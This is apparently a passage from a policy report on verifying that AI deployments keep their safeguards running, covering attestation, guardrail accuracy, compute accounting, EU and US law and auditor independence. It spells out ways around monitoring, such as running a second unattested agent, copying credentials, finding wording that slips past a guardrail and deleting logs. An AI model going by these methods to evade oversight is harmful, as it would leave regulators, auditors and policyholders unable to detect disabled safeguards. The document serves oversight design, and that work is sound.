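Anyone who obtained the signing key could issue a valid-looking statement that a program was running when it was not. Some makers generate the key inside the chip, while others generate it elsewhere and copy it in, so the factory has to be secure too. Birkholz and colleagues warn that physical possession of a machine can also make attacks possible. A verifier therefore has reason to ask who can reach the hardware as well as who can log in to it.

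Sokolov concedes that attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". A policyholder who relied on Jin and colleagues' system would have to trust Amazon to measure programs correctly and guard the keys. That is still better than trusting the insurer, because Amazon gains little when one insurer's claims queue gets shorter. But many deployments would depend on the same few hardware makers and cloud companies, and a flaw at one of them could make all of those deployments' proofs unreliable at once.

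The expected hash identifies a program but doesn't show whether the program is any good. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of software that can export confidential data. If the reviewers approved that function, the software can use it and still pass every check. Somebody competent therefore has to read the code behind the hash, and read it again whenever it changes. Weekly updates to the insurer's monitor would mean 52 reviews a year. An auditor who accepted whatever hash the insurer supplied would learn only that the insurer was running the program it had chosen.

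What the hash includes also matters. If the insurer's monitor reads its payment limit from a file after loading, the measurement is the same whether the limit is 500 dollars or 5,000. Jin and colleagues avoid this by making the guardrail's settings part of the measured program. Similarly, an attestation covers the model version only if the operator has included it in the measurement, and Sokolov notes that many deployments leave it out.

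Leaving the private agent out of the measurement creates another risk, because an agent that could run commands inside the protected area might interfere with the guardrail. Jin and colleagues recommend admitting only written instructions from the developer, and no executable code. That would rule out some useful agents, but reviewers would have far less to worry about.

A sound program can still be a poor judge. Jin and colleagues measured how well Llama Guard 3 recognised unsafe content in a public set of chat messages. Its recall was 0.54, meaning that it caught 54% of the unsafe items, and its precision was 0.59, meaning that 59% of the items it flagged really were unsafe. The F1 score combines the two:

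F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 ÷ (0.59 + 0.54) = 0.56

A valid proof would therefore accompany many unsafe answers. The fact-checking guardrail did better, catching 81% of false answers with a precision of 0.71. A developer can also study a public guardrail, find wording that gets past it, and then deploy the agent with valid proofs. Jin and colleagues insist that nobody should advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. They want users to demand guardrails that researchers have tested and recommended, since few users could judge a guardrail from its code.

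An outsider learns more from attestation when the safeguard follows a simple rule than when it makes judgements. If the insurer attests a program that holds every payout above 500 dollars for a person to review, an auditor can read the rule and know what it will do. If the insurer instead attests a model that looks for unfair refusals, the auditor also needs to know how many it misses, and can't learn that from the hash.

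Finally, a guardrail has no effect on actions that bypass it. Forough and colleagues describe designs in which the model, its memory and the policy checks sit inside the protected area, while storage, tools and external services are wholly or partly outside it. They find no established system that joins all the parts of an agent. If 80% of the insurer's harmful actions passed through a monitor and it caught 54% of those, it would catch about 43% of all the harmful actions, even if every proof was valid.

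### The unattested agent

A deployer can defeat attestation by running a second, unattested agent beside the attested one. Suppose 3,000 claims reach the insurer on the night of the storm. The attested agent, with its slow monitor, decides 1,200 of them. The director of claims has a second copy set up on an ordinary server with no monitor, and it decides the other 1,800. The auditor asks for the proofs, receives 1,200, and finds them all valid.

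Attestation can show that a particular program ran, but not that it was the only one. This matters more for agents than for factory machines. An inspector can count the presses in a factory, but running a second agent takes only a copy of the software and access to the same systems.

That access is often easy to arrange. According to *Agent Authenticator* (2026), agents today typically hold "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets", meaning passwords and digital tokens that work for whoever presents them. An administrator can copy such a token from the attested agent's settings into the unattested agent's, and the payment system will treat the two agents alike. Better identity documents would not solve the problem by themselves, because an agent can present correctly issued credentials while running a compromised model, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out.

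*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a design in which an organisation refuses any request that lacks a valid signature from a registered agent. In a simulation, this stopped every attack by an outsider without credentials. With no defence, only 20% of attacks failed, because the model itself refused. But an insurer's own administrator could register the second agent. The design also checks attestation before the agent runs, which would help only if the administrator could not change what the check accepts.

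### Credentials for attested programs only

One remedy is to release the credentials only to a program whose attestation shows that it is approved. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, already offers this in its service for storing encryption keys. A customer can write a rule that lists the measurements of approved programs. When a program asks to use a key, it sends its signed attestation, which includes a public encryption key whose private counterpart exists only inside the protected area. If the measurements match the rule, the service encrypts its reply with that public key, so an administrator who intercepted the reply could not read it.

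A rule of this kind can restrain the developer, but it restrains the insurer only if somebody else controls the rule. By default, AWS gives the account that owns a key full access to that key. If the insurer owns the account, its administrator can add an unmonitored agent's measurement to the list or allow access without attestation.

The insurer's bank could play that part by accepting automated payments from the claims account only when they came with a valid proof from an approved program. The second agent could then decide claims but not pay them. But claims handlers would still need a way to make payments themselves, and they could use it to enter the second agent's decisions. The bank might notice if one handler approved a payment every five seconds all night, but not if ten handlers spread the work over a week.

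Controlling payments would not stop the insurer from using an unattested agent to draft 500 refusal letters and sending them from its ordinary email system. A policyholder could detect this only if each decision normally came with an attestation proof, so that they would notice when one was missing.

A provider can apply the same idea to the model. Agentic AI Foundation describes a scheme for customers who run a provider's confidential model on their own machines. The provider encrypts the model's weights, and a key service unlocks them only for a serving program whose measurement is on an agreed list. The program must regularly renew its authorisation, or else stop and erase the key. If the approved program included a monitor, the insurer could not remove the monitor without losing access to the model.

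That would give the provider back some of the control it gives up when an agent runs on the customer's hardware. The scheme is still at an early stage, however. In the published example, the software released a placeholder key when the measurement matched the approved one and withheld it when the measurement had changed, but the attestation evidence was invented and no real model was involved.

Future chips might enforce such conditions directly. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose enclosing each AI chip together with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The second processor could prevent a model from running unless particular safeguards were in place. It could also block the chip if its owner missed a regular update, which might be due every three months, for instance. Petrie and colleagues believe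 some version is feasible, but several technical problems remain unsolved, and they warn that early versions may have to compromise on security. Their main concern is agreements between states over the most advanced AI, so an insurer's claims agent would be a low priority.

### Accounting for all the computing

Compute accounting looks for undeclared agents by trying to account for all the work that a set of chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the basic method, which is to add up the declared and verified uses of the chips and compare the total with their capacity. If almost no capacity is left over, the chips could have done little other work.

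In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) work out how states might do this for one another. An inspector has to establish that the declarations are true and the declared uses permitted, that the known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. Attestation can help with the declared uses. For undeclared work, Baker and colleagues suggest measuring the chips from outside, for example with electricity meters.

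The simplest of their methods converts the declared work into hours of chip time:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Suppose a company runs 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and each chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. The company declares 9 × 10^23 operations. At 40% utilisation, the declared work would take 625,000 chip-hours, leaving 13% of the chip time unexplained. At 50%, it would take 500,000 chip-hours, leaving 31% unexplained.

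The inspector therefore needs a good estimate of utilisation, which can be anywhere from below 1% to around 90%. A cautious inspector would assume that the company used its chips efficiently, since a low estimate could hide undeclared work. But an honest company with inefficient software could not then account for all its chip time. Chips also often repeat calculations to save memory, so a company that declares 10^25 operations may really have needed 1.5 × 10^25.

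Baker and colleagues describe two alternatives. An inspector could estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use, although the relationship varies with the type of work and even the temperature. Or the inspector could check that each chip's power use and data traffic over time match the work the company declared. A company might disguise this pattern, and nobody yet knows how difficult that would be. The researchers expect that cheats will be able to get round the hardware methods until much more research is done, which is one reason they also recommend whistleblower programmes. At the insurer, whoever set up the second agent would know about it, and several colleagues might too.

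These methods are for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Even a 1% error in the example would leave 7,200 chip-hours unexplained, enough to run ten chips for the whole month. An insurer's unattested agent might need no AI chips of its own. The agent in Jin and colleagues' experiment ran on one modest server and sent its requests to AI models elsewhere.

Counting decisions would work better at the insurer's scale. If 3,000 policyholders received a decision and the insurer can produce only 1,200 valid proofs, then 1,800 decisions came from people or from unattested software. The auditor can find that gap without estimating utilisation, by using a count of decisions from a source the insurer can't edit, such as the bank's list of payments together with complaints from customers whose claims were refused. It would be harder to tell how many of the 1,800 decisions people really made,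 because a claims handler can put their own name to an agent's decision.

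## What the law requires of deployers and lets outsiders inspect

An insurer that can prove its monitor is running has no reason to show anyone the proof unless a contract or law requires it. The most detailed law on the subject is the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Its main duties concern high-risk systems, which either are used for a listed sensitive purpose, such as hiring or credit scoring, or form part of certain regulated products. The United States has no comparable federal law, and regulators there rely on older powers.

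### Which AI systems the EU covers, and when

As of December 2026, the European Union's rules for high-risk AI do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

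Even then, the rules will not cover a system that was on the market before the start date unless its design changes significantly. Later copies of the same model are also exempt, so a company could avoid the duties by choosing a product that went on sale in November 2027. Public authorities and their suppliers have until 2 August 2030 to comply, whatever the age of the system.

The imagined insurer's claims agent would be outside the high-risk rules in any case. PensionsEurope (2026), which represents pension funds, points out that the list's entry on insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. The claims agent handles home contents policies and sets no prices. The law firm William Fry, in *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, reads the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) as saying that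 a system used solely for claims management is not high-risk. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, but the wording of the list leaves little doubt. This is a serious gap, since a wrongly refused claim can hurt a household more than a slightly high premium.

If the same insurer also used an agent to set life insurance prices, with the same kind of monitor and log, that agent would be high-risk.

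### Logs and human oversight

*Article 12* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. It should probably record when someone switches off a monitor, but the article does not mention configuration changes. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the log must include when each use began and ended and who checked the result.

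The article does not require logs to be tamper-evident, so an ordinary file that the insurer's administrator could edit would apparently be enough. The Act also requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter how they work, but that term fits a hacker better than the insurer's own administrator.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it, for instance with a button. The provider either builds oversight measures into the system or identifies measures for the deployer to put in place.

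Paul and Nandy doubt that this works for agents. An agent that retrieves documents, scores a risk and makes a recommendation in under two seconds finishes before anyone can intervene. The objection is stronger for a stream of small actions than for life insurance pricing, because the insurer could hold each price until a person approved it.

### What deployers must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions when using a high-risk system. They must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and retain any logs under their control for at least six months. If the provider's instructions for the pricing agent required the monitor, switching it off would breach the duty to follow them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

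The duty to tell outsiders is narrower. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system according to its instructions may create a serious enough risk, it must inform the provider and the authority "without undue delay" and stop using the system. An insurer that has switched off a required monitor is no longer following the instructions, so on a literal reading the duty does not cover that case, which is the most important one here.

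A deployer must also immediately report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The insurer would probably have to file a report if the unmonitored agent charged people more because of their ethnicity, but probably not if the monitor was off for a month and nothing went visibly wrong.

Insurers that price life or health policies must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and send the authority the results, including a description of the human oversight. They must update the assessment when it goes out of date. An inspector could compare the description of oversight with what staff do, though an automated monitor might not appear in it.

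One part of the Act, which has applied since 2 December 2026, deals directly with circumvention. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider whose system could foreseeably produce such material must have safeguards that account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them, and must correct misuse that people report. A deployer breaks the ban only by using the system to generate such material, so disabling the safeguards does not break it if the deployer then uses the system for something lawful.

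### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the provider's much heavier duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. An insurer that turned a general-purpose agent into its life insurance pricing agent would legally become the provider. It would have to manage the agent's risks, document its design and assess its compliance.

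A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Removing a monitor that the provider relied on to meet those requirements could qualify, but switching it off with a setting that the provider included and assessed probably would not. Paul and Nandy observe that rewriting an agent's instructions or rebuilding the documents it draws on does not clearly qualify, although both can change its behaviour.

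The Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). If the guidelines treat removing a safeguard as a substantial modification, the deployer will be answerable for the result. The original provider would no longer count as the provider of that system, though it would normally have to give the deployer documentation and technical help.

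### What inspectors may demand

The European Union (2024) sets out inspectors' powers in its regulation on market surveillance, the official checks on whether products comply with the law. National authorities can demand documents, data and access to software, inspect a company without warning, and enter its premises. They can also obtain a product under a false identity and take it apart. The European Commission's *Article 74* applies these powers to AI systems and lets authorities carry out some inspections remotely. The national financial supervisor would normally inspect the insurer's pricing agent.

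Inspectors have the fullest access to what the provider holds. The provider must give them its documentation and the data it used to train and test the system. They can see the source code, including the monitor's, only if they need it to assess compliance and have found other tests and documents insufficient. Before ordering a company to correct a fault, an authority must usually give the company at least ten working days to respond, but it can act at once in urgent cases.

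The AI Office supervises AI built into very large online platforms and, with some exceptions, systems whose provider also makes the underlying model. It can copy records, question staff, appoint outside auditors and order a company to retain data. When a national authority asks it to investigate a suspected breach, it has up to four months to say whether it will act. These powers cover a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. For example, the AI Office could inspect how xAI runs Grok on X, but not how the insurer runs an agent it bought from Anthropic.

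These rules require documents, logs and cooperation, and an inspector can examine the running system on the day of a visit. None requires technical proof, such as remote attestation or a hash deposited with an outsider. Documents can go out of date within weeks, as in Paul and Nandy's example of the credit-advice chatbot. ETSI, a European standards organisation, has published a framework for continuous auditing, but it is not one of the official standards under the Act and does not specify which changes to a language model should prompt a new assessment.

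An insurer could still volunteer an attestation, because authorities may use evidence in any format. It would have little reason to unless the supervisor started asking for one.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries, including those of AI deployers as well as providers. A company deceives its customers if it misleads them, even unintentionally, about something that matters to their choices. A deception case therefore depends on what the company has told people. If a retailer advertised that a monitor checks every decision its AI agent makes, then switched the monitor off, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive. If the retailer had never mentioned the monitor, the FTC would have to show that removing it was unfair, which usually requires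 substantial harm to consumers.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It had reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The European Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

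Both inquiries concern companies that make the most advanced models. The FTC's demands show that an agency can obtain internal records about safeguards without a new law on AI, but only after it has chosen a company to investigate. The FTC would also be unlikely to investigate an American insurer, because federal law leaves most insurance regulation to the states. In 2023 the states' insurance commissioners adopted a model bulletin under which insurers should expect questions about their AI systems during investigations and examinations. Many states have since issued it. Unlike the EU's list, it covers claims handling.

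### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI (the most advanced models), but none had become law by 4 December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What officials could examine | Would it open an ordinary company's live deployment to inspection? |
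|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Advanced models, through evaluations | Not as Transformer describes it |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models, before the developer releases them | Not as Transformer describes it |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Advanced models, through government evaluators inside AI companies | Only the part that runs on the AI company's own systems, if evaluators may look at it |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to letting outsiders detect that the insurer has switched off its monitor. An evaluator at the AI company might be able to see the insurer's request to switch it off if the company ran the monitor on its own servers, but would learn nothing about a monitor on the insurer's machines. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, comes too early to catch a change that a customer makes months later.

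### Employees who report a disabled safeguard

An employee may know the same day that a monitor has been disabled. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected employees who report breaches of the AI Act. They can report to an authority without telling their employer first. The authority must normally acknowledge the report within seven days and respond on its substance within three months. If the employer then dismisses the employee, it has to prove that the report was not the reason.

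Protection is less certain for the insurer's administrator, because switching off the claims agent's monitor does not breach the high-risk rules. The directive also covers insurance and data protection law, so the administrator might qualify by reporting a breach of one of those. Employees who reasonably but wrongly believe that the directive covers their report are still protected, but an administrator who fears losing their job may not want to rely on their belief being judged reasonable.

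In the United States, whistleblower protection depends heavily on the employer and the kind of wrongdoing. A California law in force since January 2026 protects certain safety staff at frontier AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but it does not cover an insurer's staff. Federal law protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected securities fraud. That might cover the administrator if the insurer had told its investors that the monitor was always on.

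### Who could learn that the insurer's monitor was off

The table assumes that the insurer operates in the EU and runs both agents' monitors on its own machines.

| Who | Claims agent, December 2026 | Pricing agent, once the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance supervisor | Can demand information or inspect at any time under insurance law, but the AI Act does not oblige the insurer to report the change | Has the AI Act's powers too, and hears immediately if there is a serious incident |
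| Data protection authority | Can investigate how the agent uses personal data | The same |
| Provider | Learns only what its contract entitles it to know | Hears immediately if there is a serious incident |
| Customer | Can request their personal data, normally within a month, but it is unlikely to show whether the monitor was on | Must also learn that the insurer uses AI in the decision, and can ask what part it played |
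| Employee | Can report the change the same day, with uncertain protection | Can report the change the same day, with clearer protection |

Without a tip from an employee, the supervisor would discover a disabled monitor only by chance. Suppose it examines the insurer's systems once every three years, at a random time, and the pricing agent's monitor is off for 90 days. The chance that the visit falls within those 90 days is 90 ÷ 1,095, or about 8%. If the insurer keeps accurate logs for the minimum six months, a later visit could also expose the lapse, which raises the chance of discovery to about 25%. The AI Act sets no such minimum for the claims agent's logs, so the insurer could delete them the next day unless another law required it to keep them.

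## Who should be able to verify a deployment

A verifier checks claims about a deployment's configuration, such as the imagined insurer's claim that a monitor reviews every payment. Regulators have some legal powers to check such claims, but an inspector who visits every few years will miss most lapses. The insurer's internal auditors, its AI provider, its customers, an outside audit firm and the public could all do some of the checking.

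### What a verifier needs

A verifier needs access, competence, independence and the power to act on a bad result. Access means being able to obtain evidence that the deployer did not select, so an auditor who reads ten sessions the deployer picked out does not have it. Competence means being able to tell from the evidence whether a safeguard was running and whether it was effective. A verifier is independent if it has nothing to gain or lose from the result. It has power if its findings can cause the deployer to lose something, such as a licence, a contract or its reputation.

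Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the requirements for evaluators of its models, and rules out evaluators who own shares in the company.

More of one quality rarely makes up for a lack of another. Suppose an auditor finds 90% of disabled monitors but reports only 20% of those it finds, to keep its clients, and the regulator acts on half of the reports. Then only 9% of disabled monitors (0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5) have any consequence for the insurer. Better tools that let the auditor find every disabled monitor would raise this to 10%, whereas reporting everything it already finds would raise it to 45%.

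### Six candidates

| Candidate | Access | Competence | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Full, on any day | Knows the business, but perhaps not AI | Low, because the insurer employs it | Can report to the board |
| Provider | Whatever runs on its own servers | High on the model, low on insurance | Limited, because it wants to keep the customer | Can end the service |
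| Customers | Their own claims | Low for most households | High | Can complain or leave |
| Paid outside auditor | What its contract allows | High if it specialises | Low if the insurer chooses and pays it | Can refuse to approve |
| Regulator | Wide, but it visits rarely | Varies | High | Can fine or forbid |
| Public | What the insurer publishes | Varies, with some experts | High | Can damage a reputation |

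Internal auditors could examine the monitor on the night of the storm, read every setting without a confidentiality agreement, and ask who wanted it changed. If a developer had forgotten to switch the monitor back on, the auditors would probably be the first to find out. They can do much less when the board supports the change, because they report to the board.

The provider knows its model and harness better than any outsider, can compare one insurer with many others, and can cut off an agent within minutes. But it would be reporting on a customer whose fees it wants to keep, and the report might also reveal a fault in its own product. For example, the insurer might have turned off the provider's monitor because the monitor kept halting legitimate claims.

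Policyholders suffer from wrongful refusals, so they have the least reason to overlook them. A large customer, such as a housing association that buys cover for 5,000 tenants, could demand a right to inspect the deployment as part of its contract. A single household lacks that bargaining power and sees only its own claim, from which it can learn almost nothing about whether the monitor was on.

An outside audit firm can employ specialists who would not have enough work at a single insurer, and it can apply the same tests to all its clients. However, the insurer would normally choose and pay the firm, and a firm known for finding faults may struggle to attract clients.

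Regulators do not depend on the insurer for business and can punish it. But they supervise many companies and may employ few people who can evaluate an AI monitor.

The public is too large for any company to win over completely, and it includes people with the skill and patience to investigate. Users exposed both 2025 changes to Grok's instructions. But the public can check only what it can see, and xAI's published prompts left out an instruction Grok was using.

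Combining an outside auditor's skill with a regulator's independence and power would address most of these weaknesses. The regulator could choose the auditor and act on its report, and the insurer could pay into a fund instead of paying the auditor directly. A field experiment in India tested a similar arrangement for pollution audits.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid an auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in its air and wastewater, and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which factories could no longer choose their auditor.

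The existing rules included protections against dishonest audits. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Yet plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (480 dollars) on average for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

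The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and moved the other 233, which they had selected at random, to a new one. It made four changes:

1. A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineers from independent colleges took a random 20% of the readings again, without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
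4. In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants, which showed how unreliable the audits were. For airborne particles such as soot, the auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. The auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found 19% in that range. An auditor inventing a reading might well choose that range, because the plant would pass without the reading looking suspiciously low.

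The gap between auditors and colleges was much smaller under the new system. These are approximate figures for all pollutants together.

| Readings within the legal limit | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the draw had assigned them to the plant than under the old system, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest firms.

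About six months after the last audits, plants with assigned auditors also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). For one common measure of wastewater pollution, that would be a fall of about 43 milligrams per litre, where the legal limit was 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The average difference also depends partly on a few very dirty plants. It shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

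The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. The plants that cleaned up were mainly those far above the limit, probably because of the regulator's penalties. When its own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases for plants less than 1.5 times over the limit, so an honest report posed little risk to them.

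More frequent inspections seem to have achieved less than better audits. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' report to a funder, describes a second part of the project that raised government inspections from about two a year to four. Plants received more citations for violations, but in a preliminary analysis their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers suggest that too many steps still separated an inspection from the threat of a penalty.

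Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new audit system cost about 1,300 dollars per plant and brought benefits worth 7,300 dollars, though they left out some of the plants' costs of cutting pollution. They introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution at the assigned plants jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. The study lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that over a longer period the people doing the rechecks might collude with the auditors.

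### From pollution audits to AI audits

An audit firm that the insurer chooses has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat. Certificates and rotation did not keep those auditors honest, so these measures would probably not be enough for AI audits either. A regulator could instead keep a list of qualified firms, draw one at random for each insurer, pay it from a levy on all insurers, and have a second firm repeat a fifth of the checks.

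An AI agent could be easier to recheck than a factory. A factory's pollution may change in the ten days between two measurements, so a dishonest auditor can blame a discrepancy on the delay. If an outsider holds the hashes of the insurer's log, two auditors can examine the same sessions. The log also reduces the problem of announced visits. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day. The insurer could also switch on its monitor for a visit, but it could not add the monitor to last month's records without leaving a trace.

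However, judging a safeguard is often harder than measuring soot. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra is concerned with humanity losing control of advanced AI, for which no settled measurements exist. An insurer can make simpler claims. For example, an auditor can check whether a person approved every payout above 500 dollars about as objectively as they can check compliance with a pollution limit. A claim that the monitor catches unfair refusals is harder to check, because people first have to agree on test cases and a pass mark. AI audits could start with the simple rules while researchers develop those tests.

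Random assignment also requires enough auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment. If only three firms understood insurers' AI agents, each would expect to meet the same clients again and might not want to offend them. Auditors would also need time to learn how an insurer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning a firm for more than one year for complicated work such as financial audits, which would also suit audits of AI agents.

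Honest audits will change only the behaviour that the regulator punishes. If it fines insurers for switching off a monitor for months but not for a single night, they may still switch it off for a night. The regulator also has to pursue missing reports. In each year of the experiment, about 30% of the plants filed no audit, although the penalty could be closure. Some had shut down or disputed that the rule applied to them, but others risked the penalty.

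### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An auditor that takes no money from the company it audits is still not independent if that company controls what the auditor sees. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, encountered this problem when it investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That investigation did not concern a deployment's safeguards, but a deployer could restrict its auditor in the same ways.

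Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for the work for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

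Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could "accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

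Anthropic also influenced what METR examined. Midway through the review, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on the subject. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

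METR had described similar pressures earlier in the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each withdraw from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* without METR telling the public. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR (2026) disclosed that when it evaluated the model Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

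Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR lacks independence, enough staff and any authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The point about authority is hard to dispute, but METR's dependence has not prevented it from criticising the company. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic had given METR a private version of its risk report, so METR had more evidence for this judgement than the public did.

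A committee of the British parliament then asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. The company refused on 4 December in a letter from its head of UK and Ireland, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", but said the missing information was too commercially sensitive to share. The committee's chair replied that day, in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), that this was a reason not to publish the information, but didn't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that the US Congress should subpoena the full report.

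Byrne's argument is strong, because Anthropic says its concern is competitors and the committee is not one. The committee would still need secure storage and expert advice to use the evidence well. For deployments, a law or contract could avoid such disputes by fixing the auditor's access in advance. The deployer should not be able to end that access just because it dislikes a question, and the auditor should be free to tell the public what the deployer withheld.

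### Objections to outside verification

Companies have reason to worry that a verifier will leak their trade secrets. METR (2026) reported two security incidents at METR. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An auditor that held the secrets of fifty insurers would be a more attractive target. It could reduce the risk by reading the agent's instructions on the insurer's premises and taking away only its conclusions and a hash of the text.

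Managers could misuse a record of who changed a safeguard, because it also shows how their staff work. For example, an insurer that logged how long each claims handler took over an approval might pressure the slowest, who may be the only ones reading the requests. The insurer can log changes to safeguards without recording everything its staff do, replace names with codes that only internal audit can look up, and forbid managers to use the data for performance reviews. An auditor looking for careless approvals usually needs only the range of times across the team. Some surveillance remains, which is easier to justify for the ten people who can switch off the monitor than for the hundreds who cannot. The record can also protect those ten, since an administrator could use it to prove that they acted on a director's orders.

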